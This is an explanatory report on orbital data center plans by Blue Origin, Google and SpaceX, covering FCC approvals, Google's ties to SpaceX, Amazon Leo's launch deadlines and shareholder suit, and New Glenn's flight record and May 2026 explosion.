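The FCC has not announced a decision on Sunrise. It accepted the application for filing on April 17, according to its *Applications Accepted for Filing* (2026). Acceptance means only that the application passed an initial review and that the public could comment on it.

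The FCC's treatment of SpaceX is the best clue to what comes next for Sunrise. On November 25 the agency approved SpaceX's computing constellation, Starmind, which could have up to a million satellites. It dismissed environmental objections as outside its authority and set aside concerns about optical astronomy, according to Sina's *100万颗卫星抢先获批* (2026). Sunrise faces much the same main objections and is about a twentieth of the size. Carr also praised the constellations of SpaceX's competitors when he announced the decision.

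Approval therefore looks likely, although SpaceX has asked the FCC to judge Sunrise by the arguments Amazon made against Starmind. But Blue Origin might not get everything it wants. Aviation Week's *FCC Greenlights SpaceX Plan For Orbital Data Centers* reports that the first Starmind satellites are due to deploy by 2033. If that date is a condition of SpaceX's license, the FCC may set deadlines for Blue Origin too.

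A court could still order the FCC to study the environmental effects of orbital data centers, which would probably delay Sunrise as well as Starmind. Before the Starmind decision, Earthjustice attorney Jan Hasselman said the coalition would sue if necessary to make the FCC carry out a review. *Astronomers Warn SpaceX's Orbital Data Centers Could Threaten Night Sky* (Keith, 2026) reports that the American Astronomical Society has continued to object since the approval.

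### How direct is the rivalry with Google?

Blue Origin and Google are at different stages and may not be after the same customers.

| | Project Sunrise (Blue Origin) | Project Suncatcher (Google) |
|---|---|---|
| In orbit now | Nothing | One satellite with four TPUs |
| Next steps | TeraWave launches from late 2027; no date for Sunrise | Two satellites in 2027, several rack-sized ones in early 2029 |
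| Scale | Up to 51,600 satellites | 81 satellites in the example cluster |
| Chips | Not announced | Google's TPUs |
| Likely users | Outside companies | Google itself, cloud customers or both |

Blue Origin tells the FCC that Sunrise will serve "the broad AI data center market" and help American companies that develop or use AI. Blue Origin has no large AI model, so it would have to rent out computing to earn money from Sunrise. Google could instead use Suncatcher to run its own Gemini models, and then the two companies would not be competing to rent out satellite computing. Google could also become a Sunrise customer if it needed more capacity than it could launch.

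Blue Origin and Google would compete directly for AI companies' business if Google rented out its orbital TPUs through Google Cloud, as it already does with TPUs on the ground. Blue Origin expects to have competitors, since one of its arguments for a license is that competition among orbital data centers will improve the service. Both companies would also compete with data centers on the ground, which are much cheaper for now.

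Google has a clear lead in computing hardware, because its engineers can use results from the prototype to improve the next satellites. Blue Origin's application is evidence that it wants to enter the business, but not much evidence of whether it can build a working system. If the FCC approves the 51,600 satellites and waives the deadlines, Blue Origin would not have to launch any of them.

Blue Origin could catch up, because it has its own heavy-lift rocket and now has more money. It also has some time. If Beals is right that computing in orbit will take more than five years to become cheaper than computing on the ground, the two companies are unlikely to compete for many paying customers before the early 2030s.

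## Why would Google look beyond SpaceX?

Google has not said publicly why it chose Blue Origin over SpaceX for the 2029 launch. The best-supported explanation is that SpaceX's Falcon rockets have too little room for large computing satellites, while its much bigger Starship is still making test flights. Google may also want a second supplier, since SpaceX now competes with it in AI. But Google still has close ties to SpaceX. It owns between 4 and 5 percent of the company, has agreed to rent computing from it for $920 million a month, and flew its Suncatcher prototype on a SpaceX rocket seven weeks before announcing the Blue Origin deal.

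### From launch company to AI rival

SpaceX launches more rockets than any other company. In early 2026 it also became a direct competitor of Google in AI. On January 30 it asked the FCC for permission to fly up to one million computing satellites, and in February it merged with xAI. Telecompetitor reported that Musk was already considering data centers in space at the time.

xAI's Grok models compete with Google's Gemini. The merger also brought SpaceX large data centers in Memphis, Tennessee, and SpaceX rents computing to other AI companies, much as Google Cloud does. According to The Straits Times' *SpaceX inks $38.7 billion computing power deal with Google* (2026), xAI has fallen behind on coding and is betting on its data centers instead. Google Cloud still has a huge lead in that business. In the spring it had more than $460 billion of signed contracts that it had yet to fulfill.

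SpaceX made its stock market debut in June 2026, and The Straits Times describes computing infrastructure as the key business it promoted to investors. Morales (2026), in *Google signs $920M monthly compute deal with SpaceX*, reports that the company's projected annual revenue from data centers exceeds its combined 2025 revenue from Starlink, launches and AI. Those data centers are on the ground, and SpaceX's computing satellites are still only planned, so its success in signing up computing customers is not evidence that anyone will pay for computing in orbit.

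### What the FCC approved

The FCC approved SpaceX's constellation, Starmind, six days after Google and Blue Origin announced their agreement, so the approval can't explain Google's choice. But Google had known about the application for almost ten months.

Each SpaceX satellite would be 70 to 75 meters in size, according to *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026). That is about the length of a Boeing 747, so the satellites would have to fold up for launch. They would fly at altitudes of 500 to 1,002 km. Google's example cluster would fly within that range, at 650 km, so Google may have to coordinate its orbits with SpaceX whichever rocket it uses.

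Like Blue Origin's Sunrise, Starmind would communicate mainly by laser. SpaceX is allowed to use radio only as a backup and in emergencies, to track and command the satellites, according to CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation*. It must avoid interfering with other operators, on much the same terms that Blue Origin proposed for Sunrise. Amazon's satellite business and the satellite company Viasat were among those that objected to SpaceX's application.

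EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan for Up to 1 Million Orbital Compute* (2026) describes the order as granted in part and deferred in part. The FCC deferred one question, whether SpaceX may dispose of some satellites without sending them back into the atmosphere to burn up.

*FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* (Smith, 2026) lists the four deadlines that come with the approval. The last column shows the average number of satellites SpaceX would have to launch each day to get from one deadline to the next, not counting replacements.

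| Deadline | Satellites required | Launches per day since the last deadline |
|---|---|---|
| November 2033 | 1 | – |
| November 2035 | 100,000 | about 137 satellites |
| November 2038 | 500,000 | about 365 satellites |
| November 2040 | 1,000,000 | about 684 satellites |

Every 15 days at the final pace, SpaceX would launch as many satellites as Starlink now has. If a Starship could carry 50, a hypothetical number, SpaceX would need about 14 flights a day. Starship is nowhere near that rate. It made a test flight on November 14, 2026, according to *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers* (Neenan, 2026).

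SpaceX has 12 years to launch half of the constellation and 14 to finish it, instead of the FCC's usual six and nine. Blue Origin is therefore more likely to get long deadlines for Sunrise, even if it doesn't get the waiver it wants.

SpaceX's license allows it to build Starmind, but the first deadline requires only one satellite within seven years. Starmind could be competing with Suncatcher by 2029, or SpaceX could have launched nothing by then and still be in compliance. Smith notes that the Secure World Foundation, a nonprofit, lists nine companies planning orbital data centers. Five are American, and SpaceX is the only one with FCC approval so far.

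### The talks in May

Google confirmed on May 12, 2026, that it had discussed Suncatcher launches with SpaceX and others. The Straits Times reports that an unnamed person had said the SpaceX talks were about launching Google's "test products" for orbital data centers.

That description makes it hard to tell whether SpaceX lost a competition for the 2029 flight. The talks may have concerned Google's test satellites for October 2026 and 2027, in which case Blue Origin didn't take any business from SpaceX. Google may also have asked both companies for offers on a heavy-lift launch and preferred Blue Origin's.

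Since then, neither company has announced a heavy-lift Suncatcher launch with SpaceX or said that the talks are over. SpaceX launched the prototype on October 1, but booking a place on a rideshare is routine, and Google could have done it separately from the talks. The May statement shows that Google was already considering several launch companies half a year before it signed with Blue Origin.

### Google's stake in SpaceX

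Google invested $900 million in SpaceX in 2015, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Alphabet’s SpaceX bet grows 100-fold over a decade to US$94 billion* (2026). By June 30, 2026, the stake was worth about $94.2 billion, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, was by far SpaceX's largest institutional shareholder.

News reports in May gave Google's stake in SpaceX as 6.1 percent, but that figure was from the end of 2025, before the merger with xAI diluted existing shareholders. The Straits Times gives an estimate of roughly 5 percent after the merger. The June share sale, which raised $86 billion, diluted Google again. SpaceX was aiming for a valuation of about $1.75 trillion, according to The Next Web. If it sold only new shares at around that valuation, the sale would have cut Google's stake from 5 percent to about 4.75. SpaceX may have issued other shares since, so between 4 and 5 percent is a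 safer estimate.

Alphabet held 555 million SpaceX shares at the end of September, the latest date available, according to 界面's *谷歌母公司Alphabet三季度13F持仓规模达883亿美元，SpaceX为第一大持仓* (2026). It held 551 million in June. All the holdings in the September filing were worth $88.3 billion, so the SpaceX stake must have lost at least $5 billion in value over the summer.

The fact that Google didn't sell its SpaceX shares is weak evidence of loyalty, because its whole stake was subject to selling restrictions. Dina (2026), in *Google reveals it holds $94.1bn in SpaceX shares*, reports that $80 billion of the shares carried short-term restrictions and that the other $14.1 billion would stay restricted through the third quarter of 2027.

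Google's stake in SpaceX gives it only a weak reason to buy launches from the company. If SpaceX made a profit of $50 million on a flight, Google's share would be a little over $2 million. Even a small discount from another launch company would be worth more. Google has a much bigger interest in SpaceX doing well overall. At the June share price, a 1 percent fall in SpaceX's value would reduce the value of Google's stake by more than $900 million.

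### The $920 million monthly contract

On June 5, a week before its shares were due to start trading, SpaceX disclosed that Google would rent about 110,000 Nvidia AI chips from it, along with processors and memory. Google agreed to pay $920 million a month from October 2026 through June 2029, which is about $30 billion in total, or roughly $8,400 per AI chip per month. In late May, SpaceX had announced a similar deal with Anthropic, which, like Google, competes with xAI.

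The Straits Times estimates that the chips Google will use in SpaceX's data centers on the ground may draw well over 100 megawatts. The satellites on Blue Origin's New Glenn flight would probably use no more than about 2 megawatts. By that measure, Google would get around 50 times as much computing from SpaceX's data centers as from the satellites.

The contract is due to end a few months after the New Glenn launch. If that launch cost a hypothetical $200 million, Google would spend the same amount on SpaceX's computing in a week.

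Google presents its deal with SpaceX as temporary. A spokesperson called it "bridge capacity" to meet demand for Gemini Enterprise, Google's AI service for businesses. After December 31, 2026, either company can end the agreement on 90 days' notice, according to a forum post that quotes SpaceX's filing, SmokingJoe's *SpaceX has just announced that they have entered into a $920 million* (2026). If Google gave notice at the first opportunity, it would have paid the full fee for about six months, or $5.5 billion, rather than $30 billion.

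Either company can end the chip agreement with three months' notice. SpaceX could take the chips back for its own models or for a customer that pays more, and Google would have only those three months to find replacements. That risk could make Google more cautious about relying on SpaceX for launches too, although there is no direct evidence that it did.

### Possible reasons for choosing New Glenn

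No source reports Google's actual reasoning. The table separates the facts that make each explanation plausible from the step that remains a guess.

| Possible reason | What is documented | What is inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Fairing size | Google's team considered the volume of Falcon rockets a limit, and New Glenn has more room | Google chose New Glenn because of this |
| Availability | Blue Origin agreed to a launch in early 2029, and Starship is still in testing | SpaceX could not offer a suitable date |
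| A second supplier | Google talked to several launch companies | It wanted to depend less on SpaceX |
| Bargaining power | Google now has contracts with both companies | It will use one to get better terms from the other |
| Price | Nothing, because the price is secret | Blue Origin made a cheaper offer |
| Distance from a rival | SpaceX competes with Google in AI | Google wanted to keep its satellites away from SpaceX |

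Fairing size is the best-supported reason because Google's own engineers raised the problem a year before the deal. SpaceX's Falcon Heavy is more powerful than Falcon 9, but its fairing is no wider, so it would help with weight more than with bulky panels and radiators. Fairing size is therefore a good reason to pass over both Falcons, but not Starship, which is wider than New Glenn.

The case against Starship is mostly about timing. Google needs to know fairly early which rocket it will use, since the satellites have to fit inside it and withstand its vibrations. In November 2026, New Glenn had already flown for customers, while Starship was still making test flights. New Glenn was still a risky choice, since one had exploded six months earlier. But Google may have considered it less uncertain than Starship, or SpaceX may have been unwilling to commit to a date.

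SpaceX also has its own uses for Starship. It plans 42,000 Starlink satellites as well as Starmind, according to Smith, and might give them priority over Google's. This may be less of a concern than it seems for a flight in 2029, because SpaceX has no large Starmind deadline until 2035. Blue Origin also has its own satellites to launch, so using it instead wouldn't remove the problem.

Google probably looked beyond SpaceX partly because it wanted a second supplier. It had used SpaceX for the prototype, and a serious accident can ground a rocket for months. The benefit would come later, however, because for the 2029 mission Google will depend on Blue Origin about as much as it might otherwise have depended on SpaceX. A group of satellites designed to fill New Glenn's fairing may not fit on a Falcon, the rocket Google used in 2026, so Google can't simply switch rockets if New Glenn is late.

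Bargaining power would also matter more in the long run. SpaceX is unlikely to change its prices over one launch, but launching a gigawatt of computing could take more than 200 New Glenn flights. A customer buying that many launches would get much better offers if at least two companies could carry its satellites. Helping Blue Origin gain experience might be worth something to Google for that reason alone. But Blue Origin would probably survive as a competitor to SpaceX without Google's order, because it has other large customers and more than $10 billion of new funding.

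Price is impossible to judge as a motive. Blue Origin could have offered a discount to win a well-known customer, or Google could have paid extra for the larger fairing and an early date. Google's long-term need for cheaper launches is an argument for Starship as well as for New Glenn.

Google wanting to keep its distance from a rival is the weakest of the six explanations, at least on its own. Google is willing to run its AI services on chips in SpaceX's data centers and has already trusted SpaceX to launch its prototype. Blue Origin is also a rival in orbital computing.

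A more modest and plausible concern is that launching with SpaceX would give a competitor useful information. A launch company has to know the weight and shape of the satellites it carries and when they will be ready. SpaceX competes with Google in AI models and cloud computing today and may do so in orbit. Blue Origin has no AI models or cloud service, so Google might consider it safer to share these details with Blue Origin. That would be a reason to prefer Blue Origin when the rockets are otherwise similar, but probably not to accept a worse rocket.

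### SpaceX is still a possible supplier

The agreement with Blue Origin covers only one launch and does not show that Google has ruled SpaceX out. Google could buy its second heavy-lift flight from SpaceX, especially if Starship is flying regularly by then at a much lower price per kilogram.

A few events would be better evidence of a break with SpaceX. Google could leave the computing contract in 2027, although it might do that because its own new data centers were ready. It could sell most of its SpaceX shares once the restrictions end, but it might do that because $90 billion is a lot for any company to keep in one stock. The clearest sign would be a large order for New Glenn when Starship was available and cheaper, because Google would then be paying extra to avoid SpaceX. It has not visibly done that yet.

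## Where does Amazon stand?

Amazon buys more launches from Blue Origin than any other announced customer, competes with Google in cloud computing, and tried to stop SpaceX's plan for orbital data centers. It does not appear to have announced an orbital data center of its own, and the head of its cloud business called the idea uneconomical in February 2026. Amazon is instead spending its space money on Amazon Leo, a satellite internet constellation that is years behind its competitor Starlink.

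### Launches for Amazon Leo

Amazon first ordered New Glenn flights in 2022, when it still called the constellation Project Kuiper. Blue Origin announced that the contract covered 12 launches over five years, with options for 15 more. Amazon also ordered 38 launches on ULA's Vulcan Centaur rocket and 18 on Arianespace's Ariane 6. Blue Origin makes the Vulcan's main engines, so 50 of the 68 firm launches depended on the company for rockets or engines.

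By December 2026, Amazon's New Glenn order had grown from 12 launches to 24, which is consistent with Amazon having used 12 of its 15 options. The December 3 contract adds 120 more launches, starting in 2029. Fifty will use the current New Glenn, and 70 will use the 9x4, a larger version that has not flown yet. According to Amazon, the deal also includes launch and manufacturing facilities dedicated to Leo.

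Amazon's new launch contract with Blue Origin could be worth more than $10 billion, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Breaks Its Own Record With Largest Launch Contract In History* (2026), which quotes Ars Technica. The contract raises Blue Origin's share of Amazon's launch orders from less than a quarter to almost two-thirds.

The 120 launches will carry more than 5,000 later-generation satellites, including some that will connect directly to phones. That is about 42 satellites per flight. The 9x4 could lift more than 70 of the first-generation satellites at once, but the new ones are larger.

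Amazon's immediate problem is getting its first generation of satellites into orbit. It had built 1,000 by October 8, 2026, but only 396 were in orbit because launches had not kept up with production (Stanciuc, 2026, *Amazon builds 1,000th satellite, says space internet service is weeks away*). In November, a ULA rocket carrying 40 more failed. Amazon still expected to start its internet service by the end of the year (Neenan, 2026, *Amazon Locks in 120 More Launches with Blue Origin*).

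Blue Origin has contributed to the delay. The New Glenn that exploded in May was due to carry 48 Leo satellites on its next mission, according to Fierce Network's *FCC waives Amazon Leo's July 2026 satellite launch deadline* (2026).

### The FCC deadline

Amazon's license required it to have 1,616 satellites, half of the first generation, in orbit by July 30, 2026, and all 3,232 by July 30, 2029. In January 2026 it had 180 in orbit. It asked the FCC to postpone the first deadline by two years or let it keep its license for the satellites it hadn't launched.

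Amazon blamed late rockets, bad weather, technical problems and government missions that took priority. It told the FCC that it had spent more than $10 billion on the system, could build 30 satellites a week and had paid millions above the contract price to speed up launches.

SpaceX objected. It was willing to let Amazon keep launching, but wanted the late satellites to go into a new processing round, which would have taken away their priority in using radio frequencies. It argued that other operators had planned on the FCC enforcing its deadlines, and that more Amazon satellites would mean more interference.

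The FCC ruled on June 5. In the FCC's *Kuiper Systems LLC Application for Extension or Waiver of the Milestone Deadline* (2026), it let Amazon keep launching but attached several conditions:

- Amazon still has to launch all 3,232 satellites by July 30, 2029. If it doesn't, its license will shrink to the number operating on that date.
- It forfeits its bond for missing the July 2026 deadline.
- Satellites that were not operating by that deadline temporarily lose their priority over systems from later processing rounds. They get it back on March 30, 2028, or earlier if Amazon reaches the halfway mark.
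- Amazon can bring that date forward to October 30, 2027, by certifying that it has built enough satellites to reach the halfway mark and bought the launches to carry them.

The FCC was lenient mainly to protect competition. SpaceX was the only company selling broadband to American consumers from low orbit, and cutting Amazon's license would have weakened SpaceX's most advanced challenger. The FCC also saw no sign that Amazon was hoarding radio frequencies, since Amazon was building satellites and waiting for rockets.

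The 2029 deadline will be hard to meet. Amazon had told the FCC that it expected to have about 700 satellites in orbit by the end of July 2026, but it had little more than half that number in October. From then on it needed to launch about 84 a month, but it had averaged 26 between late January and early October. Its factory can build about 130 a month, so meeting the deadline will probably depend on the availability of rockets.

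The 120 new launches will do little to help Amazon meet the deadline, because they start that same year and are for later Leo satellites. The FCC has licensed 4,504 of those, and Amazon must launch half by February 2032 and the rest by February 2035. That helps explain why it ordered so many launches before finishing the first generation.

### The shareholder suit

The Cleveland Bakers and Teamsters Pension Fund, an Amazon shareholder, sued Amazon's directors in August 2023 over the 2022 contracts with Blue Origin, claiming that the directors had approved them in bad faith. According to SpaceNews, the fund alleged that the board and one of its committees had spent "barely an hour" on contracts with Blue Origin and ULA.

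According to the Cleveland Bakers and Teamsters Pension Fund's *Appellant's Opening Brief* (2025), Amazon's managers negotiated with Blue Origin for about 18 months. The fund alleged that the directors never asked whether Bezos was involved, hired no outside advisers and approved the contracts from a short summary. By the end of 2022 Amazon had paid Blue Origin $585 million, although New Glenn had not yet flown.

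The fund also alleged that Amazon had excluded SpaceX, the most experienced launch company, because of Bezos's rivalry with Musk. Its evidence was mostly indirect. A 2020 memo to the board's audit committee listed four possible launch companies, none of them SpaceX, and the records Amazon handed over contained no mention of talks with SpaceX. Amazon bought three SpaceX launches in December 2023, four months after the fund sued.

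The case depended on a rule that shareholders who want to sue on a company's behalf must normally ask the board to sue first. The fund had not asked, so it had to show that at least six of the 11 directors could not have considered the request fairly. The defendants conceded that Bezos and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, were not independent, so the fund needed four more. It argued that the other directors had handled the contracts so carelessly that they risked being held liable.

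The Delaware Court of Chancery disagreed and dismissed the suit in February 2025. Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook said directors "can always do more" but are liable for this kind of failure only if they "deliberately do essentially nothing". At the appeal hearing, the directors' lawyer argued that the directors had no reason to suspect Bezos of improper influence. The fund's lawyer answered that a conflict of interest this large required close supervision regardless of Bezos's role, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bezos-Musk Space Feud Case Lands at Delaware Supreme Court* (2025).

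The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the dismissal nine days later, on November 7, 2025, in *Cleveland Bakers and Teamsters Pension Fund v. Bezos*. Its order is a few lines long and adopts the lower court's reasons.

The directors won without a trial, so the courts did not decide whether Amazon had paid a fair price or whether Bezos had taken part in the negotiations. The 2026 contract creates the same conflict of interest on a larger scale, since Bezos owns far more of Blue Origin than of Amazon. A shareholder challenging it in the same way would need stronger evidence than short meetings and questions the directors did not ask.

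### What Amazon says about computing in orbit

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, competes with Google Cloud. AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, said in February 2026 that the cost of getting a payload into space was "massive" and that orbital data centers were "just not economical", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Blue Origin Submits Satellite Application for Space-Based Data Centers* (2026). Bill Ray, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, also thinks they are uneconomical, because launches are expensive and cooling is difficult.

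Garman has a commercial reason to be skeptical, since AWS has invested heavily in data centers on the ground. But he was talking about today's launch costs, and people who are much more enthusiastic about orbital data centers agree with him about those. Bezos thinks launch costs must first fall by a factor of 10, and Google's engineers don't expect low enough prices until the mid-2030s. Giella (2026), in *Data centers in space*, reports that Karen Howard of the US Government Accountability Office also expects data centers large enough to replace those on the ground to launch in the mid-2030s.

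The main difference between Amazon and Google for now is that Google is testing its chips in orbit, while Amazon's latest big commitments in space are for communications. The day before the Blue Origin deal, Amazon (2026) announced that it would spend nearly $2 billion on a satellite factory at the Port of Seattle and a research campus in nearby Bellevue, both for Leo. Amazon could also be working on computing satellites without having said so.

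Amazon probably doesn't need to start building orbital data centers yet. The satellites on Google's 2029 flight would use about 2 megawatts, far too little to threaten AWS. If orbital computing does become cheap, Amazon will already have its own AI chips, a cloud service to sell it through, a satellite network and more than 140 New Glenn launches on order. It would still have to learn how to power and cool its chips in space, which Google is starting to do now. Amazon could also rent computing from Blue Origin's Project Sunrise, but Blue Origin has not announced any customers for Sunrise.

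### Amazon's petition against SpaceX

Amazon took a public position on orbital data centers on March 6, 2026, when its satellite subsidiary asked the FCC to reject SpaceX's application for up to a million computing satellites. In its petition, Amazon Leo (2026) called the plan "a lofty ambition rather than a real plan" and made four main arguments against it.

**SpaceX left out basic information.** The FCC requires applicants to describe their orbits and radio signals so that other operators can work out the risk of collisions and interference. SpaceX gave partial data for three satellites, or 0.0003 percent of the total. It did not list all its orbital planes or say how many satellites each would hold. The only detail it gave about the satellites' size was that their smallest dimension would be more than 10 centimeters. SpaceX said the FCC's form could not handle such a complex system. Amazon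 replied that applicants can attach extra files, and that SpaceX had done so in 2023.

**The safety plan was too vague.** SpaceX did not assess the risk of collisions with satellites in similar orbits or say how much fuel its own satellites would reserve for avoiding them. It listed several ways to dispose of old satellites, including moving them to higher orbits, without saying which it would use where. SpaceX said 99 percent of its disposals would succeed, but Amazon pointed out that this would still leave 10,000 failures among a million satellites. Amazon also doubted that the record of SpaceX's communications satellites would apply to a completely different design.

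**SpaceX might never build the system.** The company applied for "up to" a million satellites and asked the FCC to waive the deployment deadlines and the bond. Amazon noted that ten days earlier, SpaceX had told the FCC that large bonds and strict deadlines were needed to deter speculative applications. The world launched 4,526 satellites in 2025. At that rate, launching a million would take more than 220 years. If each lasted five years, SpaceX would also have to launch 200,000 a year just to replace the old ones.

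**A license alone could shut out competitors.** Amazon warned that SpaceX would become a "gatekeeper to space", because other companies would have to plan around its satellites even if it never launched them. Rockets need a clear path to orbit, so a million satellites would leave fewer safe times to launch. Amazon was particularly worried about sun-synchronous orbits, which are useful for disaster response and national security.

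The first argument is the strongest, because anyone can check it against SpaceX's application. The 220-year figure is less persuasive because it assumes that the world's satellite launch rate never rises, while SpaceX's plan depends on Starship making launches much more frequent. Amazon did allow for an "unprecedented increase" in launch capacity, but didn't estimate its size.

Amazon lost on its main request when the FCC approved the constellation in November, but SpaceX did not get everything it had asked for. The approved satellites will fly at 500 to 1,002 km, whereas the original application went up to 2,000 km. SpaceX also has deadlines to meet, although they are very generous. These limits address some of Amazon's complaints, but its petition may not have caused them, since many others also commented on the application.

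### Carr's rebuke

FCC chairman Brendan Carr responded to the petition on X on March 11, long before the agency decided the case. He wrote that Amazon should worry about falling "roughly 1,000 satellites short" of its own deadline instead of filing petitions against companies that were launching thousands. Amazon had 212 satellites in orbit at the time, according to Via Satellite's *Amazon's Petition to Deny SpaceX Orbital Data Constellation Draws Criticism*.

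Carr's number turned out to be low, because Amazon was still more than 1,200 satellites short in October. But his criticism was no answer to the petition, since Amazon's delays have no bearing on whether SpaceX had supplied the required information.

Amazon's position is awkward because it criticized SpaceX for requesting a waiver after making a similar request itself. On January 30, the day SpaceX submitted its application, Amazon asked the FCC to relax Amazon's own deadline. Five weeks later, it cited SpaceX's waiver request as a sign that the company might not be serious. The two requests were different, since Amazon had satellites in orbit and a launch schedule, while SpaceX wanted a waiver before it had finished a design. Carr's remarks didn't stop the FCC from granting Amazon's waiver three months later.

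### Do the same arguments apply to Project Sunrise?

Blue Origin applied for its own computing constellation on March 19, less than two weeks after Amazon's petition. SpaceX then filed the petition with the FCC as a comment on Blue Origin's application. SpaceX called the two projects "similarly situated" and asked the FCC to apply Amazon's arguments to both, according to Payload's *SpaceX v. Amazon Heats Up at the FCC*.

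The table compares the applications as the companies first submitted them. The last three rows apply Amazon's own calculations to Sunrise.

| | SpaceX | Blue Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites | Up to 1,000,000 | Up to 51,600 |
| Altitude | 500 to 2,000 km | 500 to 1,800 km |
| Orbital data | Three sample satellites | A sample of sun-synchronous orbits |
| Satellite design | Unfinished | Unfinished |
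| Deadlines and bond | Asked to skip both | Asked to skip both |
| Time to launch at the world's 2025 rate | 221 years | 11 years |
| Replacements per year if satellites last five years | 200,000 | 10,320 |
| Failed disposals at 99 percent success | 10,000 | 516 |

SpaceX has a good case on missing information and waivers. Both SpaceX and Blue Origin applied before finishing their satellites, described only some of their orbits and asked for waivers of the rules meant to discourage speculative applications. Any argument for rejecting SpaceX's application on those grounds also applies to Blue Origin's.

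The biggest difference is size, as SpaceX applied for about 19 times as many satellites as Blue Origin did for Sunrise. Replacing Sunrise's satellites every five years would still mean launching more than twice as many a year as the whole world did in 2025. But a large increase in launch capacity could make that possible within a couple of decades, so Amazon's claim that such a plan is practically impossible is much weaker against Blue Origin.

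The argument about crowding is harder to dismiss. All of Sunrise's satellites would use the sun-synchronous orbits that Amazon wanted to protect. Amazon describes Leo as a network 400 miles (about 640 km) above Earth, which is within Sunrise's range of altitudes, so Leo satellites might have to avoid Blue Origin's as well as SpaceX's.

SpaceX was asking for equal treatment without conceding that Amazon was right. That request could help Blue Origin now that the FCC has approved SpaceX's constellation despite Amazon's objections.

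### Why Amazon and Blue Origin are not one competitor

Amazon owns Leo, and Bezos owns only a small part of Amazon. News reports often confuse Amazon with Blue Origin. Broadband Breakfast wrote that Bezos owns both Blue Origin and Amazon Leo, and Fierce Network described Blue Origin as Amazon's rocket company. Payload once named Blue Origin as the source of Amazon's objections.

The difference matters because Amazon's directors have a legal duty to Amazon and all its shareholders. The pension fund could sue over Bezos's conflict of interest only because the companies have different owners, whereas a single company would just be moving money between divisions.

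The pension fund argued that Leo and Blue Origin were parts of "an integrated enterprise" that Bezos had divided between two companies. Some evidence supports this view. Bezos is Amazon's executive chairman, Amazon's payments helped Blue Origin before New Glenn could fly, and Amazon has now invested in Blue Origin directly. These ties give both companies good reasons to cooperate, but they don't show that anyone runs the companies as one business.

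Amazon's and Blue Origin's public positions on orbital computing suggest that the two companies don't share a single strategy. Garman called orbital computing uneconomical only a month or so before Blue Origin told the FCC that it would make computing cheaper. Amazon also made arguments in its petition that SpaceX could use against Blue Origin's application, less than two weeks before Blue Origin filed it.

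Blue Origin may eventually compete directly with Amazon. Its planned TeraWave network would serve businesses, data centers and governments, and Amazon wants the next generation of Leo to serve large companies and governments that need to move a lot of data. The overlap is partial, because Leo will also sell internet service to households and connect phones. But a single owner would have little reason to build two constellations, each with thousands of satellites, for many of the same customers.

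If both plans go ahead, Amazon will be in much the same position as Google, paying Blue Origin to launch its satellites while Blue Origin builds a rival network. Amazon has more at stake, because it has ordered 144 New Glenn launches and Google has ordered one. Blue Origin plans to start launching TeraWave in late 2027, when Amazon will still need New Glenn to help meet the FCC's 2029 deadline.

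## Can New Glenn deliver, and whose satellites fly first?

New Glenn will probably be able to launch Google's satellites in 2029, but a first-quarter launch looks optimistic. The rocket has flown only three times, and it lost its customer's satellite on the third flight. The next New Glenn exploded on the launch pad in May 2026, and none has flown since. Google's single flight is a tiny share of New Glenn's bookings, most of which are Amazon's, but it is scheduled for when Amazon will be rushing to meet its July 2029 deadline.

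### Three flights

New Glenn has two stages. The booster lifts the rocket off the ground and then lands on a ship so it can fly again. The upper stage takes the payload to its orbit, and Blue Origin uses it only once.

| Date | Payload | Reached the right orbit? | Booster |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 16, 2025 | A payload for the Pentagon | Yes | Failed to land |
| November 13, 2025 | Two NASA spacecraft bound for Mars | Yes | Landed |
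| April 19, 2026 | AST SpaceMobile's BlueBird 7 | No | Flew for a second time and landed |

The first flight carried a payload for the Defense Innovation Unit, according to Albon's *Blue Origin’s New Glenn rocket debuts* (2025). The booster failed to land because three of its engines didn't reignite properly. Blue Origin hoped to fly again in late spring, Roulette reported for Reuters, but the second flight took place in November. Chief executive Dave Limp called it "a very nominal mission" in an interview carried by isstracker.pl's *Blue Origin planning next New Glenn flight for early next year*.

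On New Glenn's third flight, Blue Origin reused a booster for the first time, but the upper stage failed. The stage had to fire twice to reach the planned orbit. SpaceNews' *Blue Origin completes investigation into New Glenn launch failure* reports that it had a temperature problem before the second burn, and that one of its BE-3U engines then produced too little thrust. The failure left AST SpaceMobile's BlueBird 7, meant for a network that connects directly to ordinary phones, in too low an orbit. The satellite's electric thrusters were too weak to raise it from there, The Space Review reports, so the company had to give it up. The Federal Aviation Administration grounded New Glenn, then closed the investigation and allowed flights to resume in May.

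Three flights are too few to show how reliable a rocket is. A rocket that works 90 percent of the time has about a 27 percent chance of failing at least once in three flights. But Google is putting several satellites on one rocket, so it could lose all of them in a failure like April's.

### The explosion on May 28

On May 28, a week before its planned fourth flight, New Glenn exploded during a hotfire test, in which Blue Origin clamps the rocket to the pad and fires its engines. Nobody was hurt. The 48 Amazon satellites due on that flight were not on board, according to a correction in Spaceflight Now's *Blue Origin identifies engine issue behind New Glenn explosion* (2026).

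The explosion started at the main oxygen valve of one of the booster's seven BE-4 engines, according to Blue Origin's *GS1-3 Hotfire Updates* (2026). Engineers confirmed this by inspecting the wreckage. The company decided to make small changes to the valve that it could fit to existing engines, and expected the new parts by the end of August. It was still checking other possible causes.

The faults in April and May were in different engines on different stages, so repairing one did not fix the other. The next flight will have to show that both repairs work.

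The valve problem could also affect ULA's Vulcan, which uses the same BE-4 engine, according to AIAA's *Blue Origin Identifies BE-4 Valve as Cause of New Glenn Test Explosion* (2026). A BE-4 fault could therefore ground two of Amazon's main rockets at once, and Amazon would then need even more New Glenn flights once they resumed.

### Rebuilding the only pad

New Glenn had one working launch pad, at Launch Complex 36 in Cape Canaveral, Florida. The explosion destroyed the lightning tower and the transporter-erector, the machine that carried the rocket to the pad and raised it upright. The fuel and oxygen tanks, which take a long time to replace, survived in good condition. A booster and three upper stages in a nearby building also survived.

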